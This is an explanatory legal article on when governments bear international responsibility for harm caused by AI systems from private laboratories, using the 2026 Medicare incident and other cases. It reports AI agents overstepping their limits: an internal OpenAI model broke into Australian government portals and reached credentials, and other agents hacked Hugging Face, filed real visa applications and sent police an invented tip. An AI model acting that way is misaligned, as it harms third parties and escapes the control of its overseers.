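# Government responsibility for dangerous AI systems built by private laboratories

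## The parties and the kinds of responsibility

Government responsibility for privately built AI is the question of when a state must answer for harm from an AI system that a private company designed and ran. It involves international law, which governs what states owe one another, and national law, which governs what companies and public authorities owe the people they injure. The question has become practical because private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both in the United States, build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and a program on a server in one country can act on computers in another within seconds.

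### How a laboratory builds and uses a model

A private AI laboratory is a company that designs, trains and usually sells AI models. A model is the finished program that turns an input, such as a written request, into an output. A laboratory whose models are among the most capable yet built is called a frontier developer. Many of its models can work as AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, often without human approval for each step.

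Older AI programs followed explicit instructions. To make one recognise apples, a programmer had to write down every feature that separates an apple from a pear. In machine learning, developers instead supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it picks out the recurring patterns. Boutin uses this comparison in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* to explain why the results surprise even the system's developers. Nobody wrote the rule that the trained system follows, so its developers usually cannot explain a given output, and a system with some autonomy may behave unexpectedly. Developers therefore learn what a model can do mainly by running it, sometimes on deliberately dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a practice network.

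Laboratories also use models they have not released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Safeguards are often weaker than in a public release because the users are employees rather than anonymous customers. Some companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal models also often have wider permissions. They may read the company's private code, write new code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do on the company's servers. Their work can also be more consequential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the company's model Claude as taking a very active part in designing its successor.

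Outsiders see little of this. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors notice when a released model goes wrong, but Kwon and Casper point out that the public learns of an internal model only when the company chooses to disclose it. The problem will get worse if, as the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) forecasts in its opening, companies use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else can use them.

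Harm can come before any product exists, because an internal agent can already have a capable model, tools and a connection to the outside world. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Yet much AI regulation follows the pattern of product law, in which a company's duties begin when it puts something on the market.

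### The parties

The developer trains the system and decides how to test and use it. The home state is the one in whose territory or under whose jurisdiction the developer works, and it can inspect, fine or stop the developer as far as its own law allows. The affected state is the one that suffers harm from the system. If the system was developed under another state's jurisdiction, lawyers call this transboundary harm, and the affected state has authority over the damaged computers but usually very little over the people who launched the system. When a developer harms people in its own country, the home state is also the affected state, and most of the dispute stays within national law.

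The people harmed are a separate party, because their interests can differ from those of their government. A government may care most about the security of its networks or its relations with the home state, while an injured patient wants compensation. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke objects that AI systems already cross borders without accountability to the populations they affect, and that differences between national rules make it harder to agree on shared rules on responsibility. His examples are systems in open use, such as cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients with skin tones missing from its training data. People harmed by a laboratory's internal model are in an even weaker position, because they may never have heard of it.

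### Four questions about one accident

Suppose a laboratory in state A hires a testing firm to measure how well its new, unreleased agent does research. The firm's engineers ask the agent to collect figures on hospital waiting times and by mistake leave it an open internet connection. The agent finds a flaw in the network of a hospital group in state B, gets in and overwrites a settings file. The network goes down for two days. Surgeons postpone operations, and several patients suffer lasting injury. A month earlier, the same agent had escaped from another test, and the laboratory had reported the escape to A's AI safety office. A's law gave the office the power and the duty to halt unsafe tests, but the office filed the report and did nothing else.

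Who is responsible? In ordinary speech the word covers at least four different questions.

*Who caused the harm* is a question of fact. The nearest cause is the testing firm, whose engineers left the connection open. The laboratory, which built the agent, and the hospital group, which ran a network with a flaw in it, are more distant causes.

*Who must explain it?* Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. Suppose A's law puts this duty on the developer, regardless of who ran the test. Then the laboratory's executives must appear before the regulator, but its engineers don't have to. Publishing an apology on the company's website would not be enough, because that does not explain its conduct to a body that can impose consequences.

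*Who must pay or be punished?* Liability is a duty to compensate for harm. It may depend on fault, meaning proof that the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally, or it may be strict, meaning the injured person need not prove fault. Suppose that hospitals in B are strictly liable to their patients when equipment fails. The hospital group then pays first, even though it did not break into anything, and must try to recover the money from companies abroad. Criminal courts commonly look for a guilty state of mind before they punish anyone, and in this case nobody meant any harm.

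State A had the duty and the power to prevent it, through its safety office. State B had good reason to want the test stopped but no authority to stop it.

So the testing firm caused the outage, the laboratory must explain it, the hospital group pays for it, and state A could and should have prevented it. Any one of these answers can change while the others stay the same. Without the report of the earlier escape, the case against A would be weaker, but the hospital group would owe its patients the same amount. If B required patients to prove fault, the laboratory or the testing firm might have to pay instead, but A's failure would be just as serious.

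A government may therefore bear responsibility for an accident it did not cause, and even if a company pays in full, the question of whether the government failed remains open. Similarly, Boutin argues that individual and state responsibility exist side by side, and neither replaces the other. She writes about military AI but considers many of her arguments relevant to how states use and regulate AI more broadly.

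### The basic rule of state responsibility

Between states, the word has a narrower meaning. State responsibility is the set of legal consequences that follow when a state breaches an international obligation that binds it. The basic rule is Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which lawyers usually call the Articles on State Responsibility. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission

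- is attributable to the state under international law, and
- constitutes a breach of an international obligation of that state.

Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of the state. A state cannot act by itself, so the International Law Commission looks for some action or omission by a human being or a group. An AI agent is neither, so on that reading, even when a ministry runs the agent, the relevant conduct is that of the officials who launched it or failed to stop it.

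International law treats the state as a single unit when assigning responsibility. Ministries, courts, provincial governments and town councils are all organs of the state, so a national government cannot avoid responsibility because a regional authority was at fault. This matters for AI because regional governments, such as those of California and New York, set some of the rules for frontier developers.

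Omissions count as much as actions, and claims against states have been based on them at least as often. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, found Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did nothing to warn other states. The safety office that filed away a warning and forgot it would likewise have committed an omission attributable to state A.

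Breach is the harder condition to meet. The Articles are secondary rules, which determine when a state has broken an obligation and what follows. The obligations themselves, called primary rules, come from treaties and custom. A claimant for B would still have to find a rule of international law that required A to supervise its laboratories. The safety office's duty under A's own law would not be enough, because a state can break its own law without breaking international law. But if an international duty did exist, A could not plead that its legislature had left AI research unregulated, since under Article 3 a state's internal law is no defence.

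Whether a breach requires intent or damage depends on the obligation in question. A state that has promised by treaty to enact a certain law breaks its promise by failing to enact it, even if no other state loses anything. Damage alone does not prove a breach, because a state may sometimes owe compensation for lawful conduct. When it takes property for a public purpose, for example, it commits a wrong only if it then fails to pay.

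A state in breach must make reparation, cease the wrongful conduct and, where appropriate, offer assurances that it will not recur. Australia or any other affected state might well value an end to dangerous tests more than a payment for the last test.

### The International Law Commission and the weight of its Articles

The Commission is a body of legal experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 1947 to promote the codification and "progressive development" of international law. Codification means stating precisely the rules that states already follow, and progressive development means drafting rules where there is still little state practice. The Assembly elects the 34 members for five-year terms. Wood explains in *Statute of the International Law Commission* that they serve as individuals and do not represent the governments that nominated them. He was a member when he wrote,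 and he adds that the distinction between codification and development proved unworkable, so the Commission follows essentially one procedure for both.

The Articles took 45 years, from a first report in 1956 to a last one in 2001, according to the International Law Commission's guide to its own work. The early reports dealt largely with injuries to foreigners and their property. From about 1970 the project turned to general rules that apply whatever obligation a state has broken, so they can govern a dispute about AI without mentioning it. A later report of the United Nations Secretary-General records that in December 2001 the General Assembly took note of the Articles and commended them to governments, but left open what else to do with them.

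The Articles are not a treaty, so no state has ratified them. They carry weight partly because many of them restate customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. They also carry weight because judges use them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, Second Edition* (2023) counts 453 instances, up to January 2022, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to the Articles, their earlier drafts or the commentaries.

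States disagree about how much of the text is custom. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), a statement to the General Assembly's legal committee, describes the Articles and commentaries as a dependable guide but acknowledges this disagreement. On the same day, the United States Mission to the United Nations said in its *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) that certain articles go beyond existing custom, though it also referred to the "well-accepted rules" in a number of them. Both governments oppose a treaty because they fear that negotiating one would unsettle what states already accept. According to the summary of the debate in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, other governments want a treaty because it would bring more legal certainty and give all states an equal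 part in the drafting. The Assembly will take up the question again in 2028.

The American view matters a good deal because the United States is the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic. In its statement, the United States does not identify the articles that it thinks go too far. Article 2 is unlikely to be one of them, because the Permanent Court of International Justice tied responsibility to the same two elements in 1938, and the International Court of Justice did so again in 1980, long before the Commission finished its text.

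### A company's acts are not its government's acts

International law generally does not treat the conduct of private citizens and companies as the conduct of their state. Exceptions include cases where a company acts on a government's instructions or under its control. The International Law Commission gives two reasons for this rule. It limits a state's responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and it respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

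An early example is the *Tellini* case of 1923, in which gunmen on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the border between Greece and Albania. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue, arrest and try the criminals. Under this rule, Greece could be responsible only for its own acts and omissions in connection with the killings, not for the killings themselves.

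State A is in the same position towards the hospital group. The intrusion is attributable to the private companies that built and ran the agent, and A is not responsible for it merely because the laboratory has its offices there. A may be responsible for its safety office's silence if an international obligation required A to act. The Commission's rules of attribution are exhaustive unless a state has given a specific undertaking or guarantee, so without one a claim against a government must rest on something the government itself did or failed to do. The fact that a state taxes a frontier developer and profits from its success may be a reason for a new treaty that makes the state carry the risks as well, but it does not make the state responsible under the existing rules.

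## The Medicare incident of 2026

Like the invented accident at the hospital group, the intrusion in Australia involved a private developer (OpenAI), its home state (the United States) and an affected state (Australia), but it did far less damage. It matters mainly because OpenAI took about two months to notice it and the Australian government then heard of it only from OpenAI.

### What the model did

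Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, a federal agency, runs a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which holds totals for groups of people, not records of individuals. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on the site, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

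*OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) gives OpenAI's account of the task. The company had asked an experimental internal model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had difficulty getting the figures and then took unauthorised steps that gave it access to non-public material. It examined technical information and source code, and it accessed internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials (passwords or keys that admit a user or program to a system). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient or client records. Australian officials said that the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims and personal information.

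A health economist might set a student the same task, so a government that supervised only deliberately dangerous tests would have had no reason to examine it. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model also lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. The weaker protection common inside laboratories therefore played a part here too.

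Reports differ on how many sites OpenAI's models entered. OpenAI names four organisations: Services Australia, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) repeats the Guardian's count of Services Australia plus three other systems, also four. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, compiled partly by machine from press reports, gives three websites. Four is the more reliable figure because OpenAI had the logs and named the organisations. OpenAI says its models did not access individual crime records, medical records or identifiable survey responses at the three organisations other than Services Australia.

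### Fourteen weeks

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and testing, which it was doing because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. On 10 September it emailed a publicly available government address. Bot Mutiny describes the email as five paragraphs long and reports, citing the Guardian, that OpenAI had used AI to help write it.

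Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California earlier that month. According to HeadTopics, the government did not receive formal notice until a week after the meeting, although the company had known of the breach since August.

The email then took several days to reach the national cyber security centre, and officials briefed a minister before they told the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on the BBC. HeadTopics reports that Services Australia took four days to investigate and notify the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

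Albanese made the matter public in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. A News dates his announcement to 24 September and Xinhua to Wednesday the 23rd, probably because of the time difference between New York and Australia. He told Altman that Australia was extremely concerned, and Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had problems with its protocols. In his speech to the Assembly, Albanese called the breach unacceptable and used it to argue for common standards. Australia had just joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models.

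Fourteen weeks separated the intrusion from the public announcement. Nobody noticed the intrusion for about the first eight weeks, only OpenAI knew for nearly four more, and the Australian government knew for the last two. A law requiring prompt reporting could have shortened the middle period, but it would have done little about the first eight weeks unless it also required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely. Those eight weeks also bear on any claim against the United States, because an American regulator that relied on OpenAI for information could not have known about the intrusion before OpenAI did.

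### The apology and the hearing

On 28 September OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it admitted that its models had accessed the websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to help Australia work out how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour. It also said it had added network restrictions and monitoring. It promised technical help to the four organisations and an Australian task force with independent experts. Albanese replied that the company had been constructive and open since the breach came to light.

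A parliamentary committee on artificial intelligence questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". He also said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. On the delay, he said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

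This was only partly accountability in the strict sense. OpenAI explained itself in public to elected politicians, but it had chosen when to tell the government. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Parliament in October that notification was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report in The Standard. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the June intrusion. Press reports disagree on whether the intrusion broke Australian law.

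OpenAI was also addressing a public that already distrusted AI. In a JWS Research survey in August, before the government knew of the breach, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

### The rapid review

The government announced a review as soon as the incident became public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led it. Services Australia, the Australian AI Safety Institute, the Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator took part. Bot Mutiny also lists the Office of AI, which the government had created in July to oversee the design of national AI standards.

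According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, which the department released on 24 September, the aim was to find out whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit to prepare for and respond to a cyber incident involving AI. The department asked for recommendations on

- the reporting of AI-driven incidents and of weaknesses that AI systems find,
- the division of roles within the federal government,
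- what AI companies must tell the government, and how they must cooperate during an incident,
- whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties are enough to deter such incidents, and
- how to strengthen the government's own networks.

The inquiry mainly concerned Australia's arrangements. The department did not ask the reviewers to establish why OpenAI's model behaved as it did, or why the company took nearly four weeks to send an email. Services Australia helped conduct a review of the government's response, and the four days the agency itself took were one of the matters at issue.

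On 10 November Albanese published 18 recommendations and said that the government accepted them all. The government did not publish the findings or the report. HeadTopics reported that cabinet had agreed to the new regulations only that morning, and that journalists could not study the details before they questioned him.

Several recommendations concern the companies. Under recommendation 3, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reporting, including of near misses, for example by protecting developers who come forward. Recommendation 8 concerns criminal law, including a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

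Other recommendations concern the government itself. Agencies would get clearer instructions on when to report and escalate an incident, better procedures for responding to one, and training in AI and cyber security. They would also shut down systems that do not need an internet connection or isolate them from other systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that the reviewers also want the AI Safety Institute to work more closely with the cyber agencies, and Australia to work more closely with other countries and the AI companies.

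### What the government decided

Alongside the recommendations, the government named six duties that it may place on AI developers:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
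6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first duty would matter most in a case like this one, because it covers models still in development, which a law on finished products would not. But the plan targets companies that want to operate advanced AI in Australia, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press. A foreign laboratory with no business there could harm Australians just as easily, and the new regulator would have little power over it.

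Press reports on the day differed on how far the government had gone. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report immediately when their models go wrong. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no reporting rule or start date. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", but recommendation 3 uses the word "consider", so by accepting it the government promised only to consider such reporting.

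The government made firm decisions to accept the recommendations, create an AI safety regulator and put legislation before Parliament in 2027. Albanese said the regulator would be able to impose significant penalties and that the legislation would contain mandatory safety and security protections. He did not say how large the penalties would be or when they would begin. The government has not settled the deadline under the duty to report or the protection for companies that report promptly. Changes to the criminal law remain an option for departments to study.

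National AI standards may come sooner. HeadTopics reports that they are due by the end of 2026, and Albanese said they would set out how companies must notify the government. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the regulator was still at the planning stage and that officials were considering new obligations.

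### How serious was it?

Albanese called the incident minor for personal privacy because there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained nobody's personal details. He said it was still serious and that a similar breach elsewhere might have worse consequences. The facts mostly support him on privacy. The portal held totals, the systems for individual claims were separate, and, according to Arab 48, the information the agent obtained became public later.

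Privacy is only one measure of the incident's seriousness. OpenAI says the model also reached credentials and internal files. An intruder may be able to use credentials to enter other systems later, so their exposure can matter even when the data stored with them are harmless. Nobody has reported such use. But the government has not released the findings of its review, so outsiders must rely largely on statements by OpenAI and ministers, who both have an interest in giving a reassuring account.

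Marles said the review had found Australia's cyber defences strong. That is hard to reconcile with the government learning of the intrusion from an email 84 days later, unless he meant the defences around more sensitive systems. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, was less comfortable, saying that AI had cut the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

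Some experts thought the government had done too little before the incident. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models". She wants companies to report regularly on their tests, and testers to examine how an agent pursues its goal as well as the result. In this case, a tester who looked only at whether the model had found the figures on skin medicines might have marked the task as a success.

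Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that the planned penalties will work. He told the Guardian the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. His argument has some force against fixed fines, which a large company can treat as a cost of doing business. It applies less to a regulator that can stop a company from operating in the country, but the government has not said whether the new regulator will have that power.

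The opposition Coalition welcomed the safeguards, but its cyber security spokesman, Aaron Violi, said that they should promote innovation and not stifle it. The government has a similar concern because it wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, and Marles described closer engagement with them as the main lesson of the incident. But the government has refused OpenAI and Anthropic the copyright exemptions they wanted for training their models.

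### Other incidents in 2026

Marles also called the Medicare case the first incident of its kind that anyone had reported to a government. That depends on how narrowly "its kind" is defined, since OpenAI also notified European Union authorities of the attack on Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The case was not isolated. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. He puts the true number at more than 80, though that is his own tally and his firm is a security vendor.

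The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, which OpenAI's agents probably carried out, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

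*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a later Anthropic case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a US State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

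| Developer | Victim | Country | Who discovered or disclosed it | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Services Australia and three other public bodies | Australia | OpenAI discovered it | 84 days to the government, 98 to the public |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | United States | Hugging Face disclosed it | 3 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Not specified | Anthropic disclosed it | Three to four months for the earliest |
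| Anthropic | State Department | United States | Anthropic disclosed it | About five months for the first applications |
| Anthropic | Philadelphia police, who received an invented tip | United States | Anthropic disclosed it | At least 72 days |
| Google (Gemini) | Not specified | Not specified | Google confirmed it | About four months |

The only quick disclosure came from a victim. In the other cases, the developer disclosed the incident and took more than two months to do so. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and the table cannot include incidents that neither side has noticed. Still, GovAI similarly concludes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies they had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

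In the State Department case, the United States was both the home state and the affected state. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. Australia has no such authority over a laboratory in California. Albanese could complain to Altman and promise a law for 2027.

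## When a private laboratory's conduct counts as the state's own

Albanese took Australia's complaint about the Medicare intrusion to OpenAI's chief executive. To hold the United States responsible for the intrusion itself, Australia would have to show that the acts of OpenAI's staff legally count as acts of the United States. The Articles on State Responsibility set out when a state must answer for the conduct of a person or body. Four of these rules could matter for an AI laboratory, and a claimant needs to satisfy only one. They cover organs of the state (Article 4), bodies that exercise public powers (Article 5), people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), and conduct that a state later adopts as its own (Article 11).

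### State organs and bodies with public powers

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state. The claimant must prove that the person or body is an organ and that it acted in that capacity. The first point is usually easy to prove, because a state's law names its ministries, courts and armed forces. Where the law does not settle the question or is misleading, how the body works in practice also counts, so a government cannot escape responsibility for a body that works as one of its organs by calling it something else. Commercial work is covered too, so a ministry that trains a model in order to sell it acts for the state.

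The second point excludes what officials do in their private lives. An army programmer who uses an agent at home to cheat at online poker acts as a private person. But if he uses his official position to get into a company's network and releases the agent there, the state is responsible, even if his motives are private and his superiors have forbidden it, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders.

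Article 5 extends the rule to bodies outside the government. The claimant must prove that the state's law gave the body some governmental authority and that the body was using it at the time. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when its officers arrest a passenger, but not when it sells tickets. If state A's law let a private testing firm grant or refuse licences for new AI models, the firm's licensing decisions would be acts of the state, but training a model for its own business would not.

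Laboratories do not usually hold powers of this kind. Article 5 covers only governmental authority that the law has conferred, and a company that trains a model under its ordinary freedom to do business has received none. The Commission accepts that views of what is "governmental" vary with a society's history and traditions, so one could argue that building the most capable AI systems is a governmental function because it affects a whole society so deeply. Even then, the law would have to confer the authority.

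### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8 covers private people and companies that in fact carry out the conduct in question on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A claimant who relies on instructions must show that a state organ authorised the conduct, though the work need not be governmental in nature. According to the International Law Commission, a claimant who relies on direction or control must show that the state directed or controlled the specific operation and that the harmful conduct was an integral part of it. Conduct that was only loosely connected with the operation and escaped the state's control remains private.

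A state that gives lawful instructions to a private company does not generally take on the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. Whether the state is responsible depends on whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. However, if the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the company ignored a particular order.

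International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a private group before the group's conduct counts as the state's own. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua argued that this made everything the contras did American conduct. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 1986. It held that heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended on them, did not prove that the United States had directed the contras' abuses, which they could have committed on their own. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own acts in support of the rebels.

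The appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found this too strict. In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. It held that *overall control* is enough for an organised armed group. Supplying money and equipment is not sufficient; the state must also help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, but it need not order each one. For individuals and unorganised groups, the chamber still required specific instructions.

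The International Court of Justice applied the effective control test again in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, which covered the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. The Court left open whether overall control was a suitable test for classifying a war. As a test of state responsibility, it said, overall control stretched the connection between a state and the conduct "almost to breaking point". It held that the massacre was not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide. The Court also recognized that, in rare cases, a group depends on a state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument. The group then counts as an organ of the state, and everything it does in that capacity is the state's conduct.

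*La atribución de responsabilidad internacional a un Estado* traces the dispute to a conflict between making states accountable and holding them responsible only for their own conduct. A loose test makes it harder for a government to avoid responsibility by hiring others to commit wrongful acts and claiming not to know the details, while a strict test protects it from blame for acts it neither ordered nor knew about. The article favours requiring a close link, though it accepts that accountability is important.

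When a government funds a laboratory but does not direct it, the choice between the effective control and overall control tests could decide the case. Suppose state A's science ministry pays most of a laboratory's computing costs, and an official sits on the committee that approves its research programme each year. Nobody in the ministry sees the individual experiments. In one of them, an agent breaks into a hospital network in state B. B loses under the effective control test because no official directed that experiment, but it has an argument under the overall control test because the ministry both paid for the work and helped to plan it.

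B would still have to persuade a court that a test judges made for armed groups also applies to a company. The comparison has some merit because employees, like soldiers in an organised force, follow their leaders. But a committee that approves a year of research is much less involved in a particular intrusion than a general staff is in a battle. If the ministry had only funded the work, B would lose under either test. A government lawyer would be wise to rely on the effective control test, since the International Court of Justice has twice insisted on it.

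### Conduct a state adopts afterwards

In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took the people inside hostage. The International Court of Justice treated the initial seizure as private conduct, although Iran was at fault for failing to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then approved the occupation and decided to continue it to put pressure on the United States. That decision made the continuing occupation an act of Iran.

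Under the general rule in Article 11, the claimant must prove that the state acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own, in words or through its actions. Approval alone is not enough. If a minister says she is delighted that a company's agent has exposed a rival country's secrets, her statement does not adopt the act on the state's behalf. If a state adopts only part of the conduct, it is responsible only for that part.

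### From private research to government orders

The following cases again involve the hypothetical laboratory in state A, whose agent breaks into the network of a hospital group in state B. The harm is the same in each case, and only the laboratory's connection to the government of A changes.

In a purely private training run, the laboratory pays for the run and chooses the agent's tasks. The agent's intrusion is private conduct because State A has neither told anyone to run the agent nor controlled how it runs. On the published facts, the Medicare intrusion is an example. OpenAI set the question about skin medicines, and no account of the incident mentions an American official asking for it.

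Under a voluntary testing agreement, the laboratory lets A's AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine its models before release. Responsibility then depends on who ran the agent. If the institute's officials gave it the task and left the connection open, the intrusion is A's act under Article 4. If the laboratory's engineers did so in their own test, the intrusion is private conduct, because the agreement gives the institute information but no control over the laboratory's tests.

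The difficult case is one in which the institute and the laboratory act jointly. Suppose the institute designs a break-in exercise and asks the laboratory to run it. The laboratory then acts on A's instructions, even if it agreed freely. If the institute's design required an open internet connection, B has a good case against A. If the institute told the engineers to disconnect the machine and they forgot, A can reply that the intrusion went beyond what it had asked for, unless it was also supervising the exercise closely enough to have effective control.

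If a soldier in state A's army uses a model bought from a private company to enter the hospital network, the intrusion is A's conduct because the soldier is an organ of A. The company's other work remains private, so if its researchers lose control of a different agent, the army's contract does not make that accident A's conduct. When the company's engineers operate the model for an army unit, and officers choose the target and direct the operation, Article 8 makes the engineers' actions in that operation A's conduct, even though they are not soldiers.

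The purchase is also an act of the state. Boutin argues that a state buying military AI must seek information from the supplier and test whether its forces can use the system lawfully, and that neither the technology's complexity nor the supplier's secrets excuse a failure to do so. An army that bought the model without testing it could therefore breach an obligation before any soldier used it.

If State A owns 10 per cent of the laboratory, or even all of it, the laboratory's conduct does not automatically become A's, because international law generally treats a company as separate from its owners. Disputes about this often arise in investment arbitration, where foreign investors bring claims against governments. In keeping with this separation, Viñuales's *Attribution of conduct to states in investment arbitration* treats the exercise of governmental authority and the state's direction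 or control as separate routes to attribution.

Attribution depends on how the government uses its shares. The intrusion is A's if the ministry uses its votes to make the company break into the hospital network, but it remains private if the ministry merely votes for a larger dividend. A front company with no independence might meet the complete dependence test, but a laboratory with its own management, customers and research plans would not.

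Suppose state A's security service orders a laboratory to build an agent that enters foreign hospital networks and copies their records. The laboratory builds it and tries it on a hospital group in state B. The intrusion is attributable to A even if no official named that group, because the laboratory did what A told it to do.

Now suppose the order was for a medical translation system, and the laboratory's agent breaks into the hospital network while collecting texts to train it. Building the system is attributable to A, because A ordered it. The break-in probably is not, because a translation system can be built without breaking into a hospital, so the conduct went beyond the task. B's case would be stronger if A's officials had been directing the collection of texts day by day, or if they had learned that the agent was breaking into networks and told the company to carry on.

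**Use of stolen or harmful output.** This time the laboratory acts alone. Its AI agent steals patient records, and the laboratory offers copies to A's intelligence service, which accepts and uses them. Accepting and using the records are A's own acts, and they may breach obligations A owes to B. The theft remains private conduct unless A adopts it under Article 11.

If the service tells the company to keep its access open and send new records every week, it has decided to continue a private wrong for its own purposes, much as Iran did with the embassy. From then on, it is also giving the company instructions. This would be hard to prove, because an intelligence service that benefits from a theft has strong reasons to hide it. A court may infer adoption from conduct, but B would first have to learn of that conduct.

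A's responsibility does not depend on how much money is involved. A could own the laboratory and be its largest customer without being responsible for the break-in. But a single order to attack the hospital would make A responsible for that attack, even if A had never paid the company anything.

### Anthropic and the defence department

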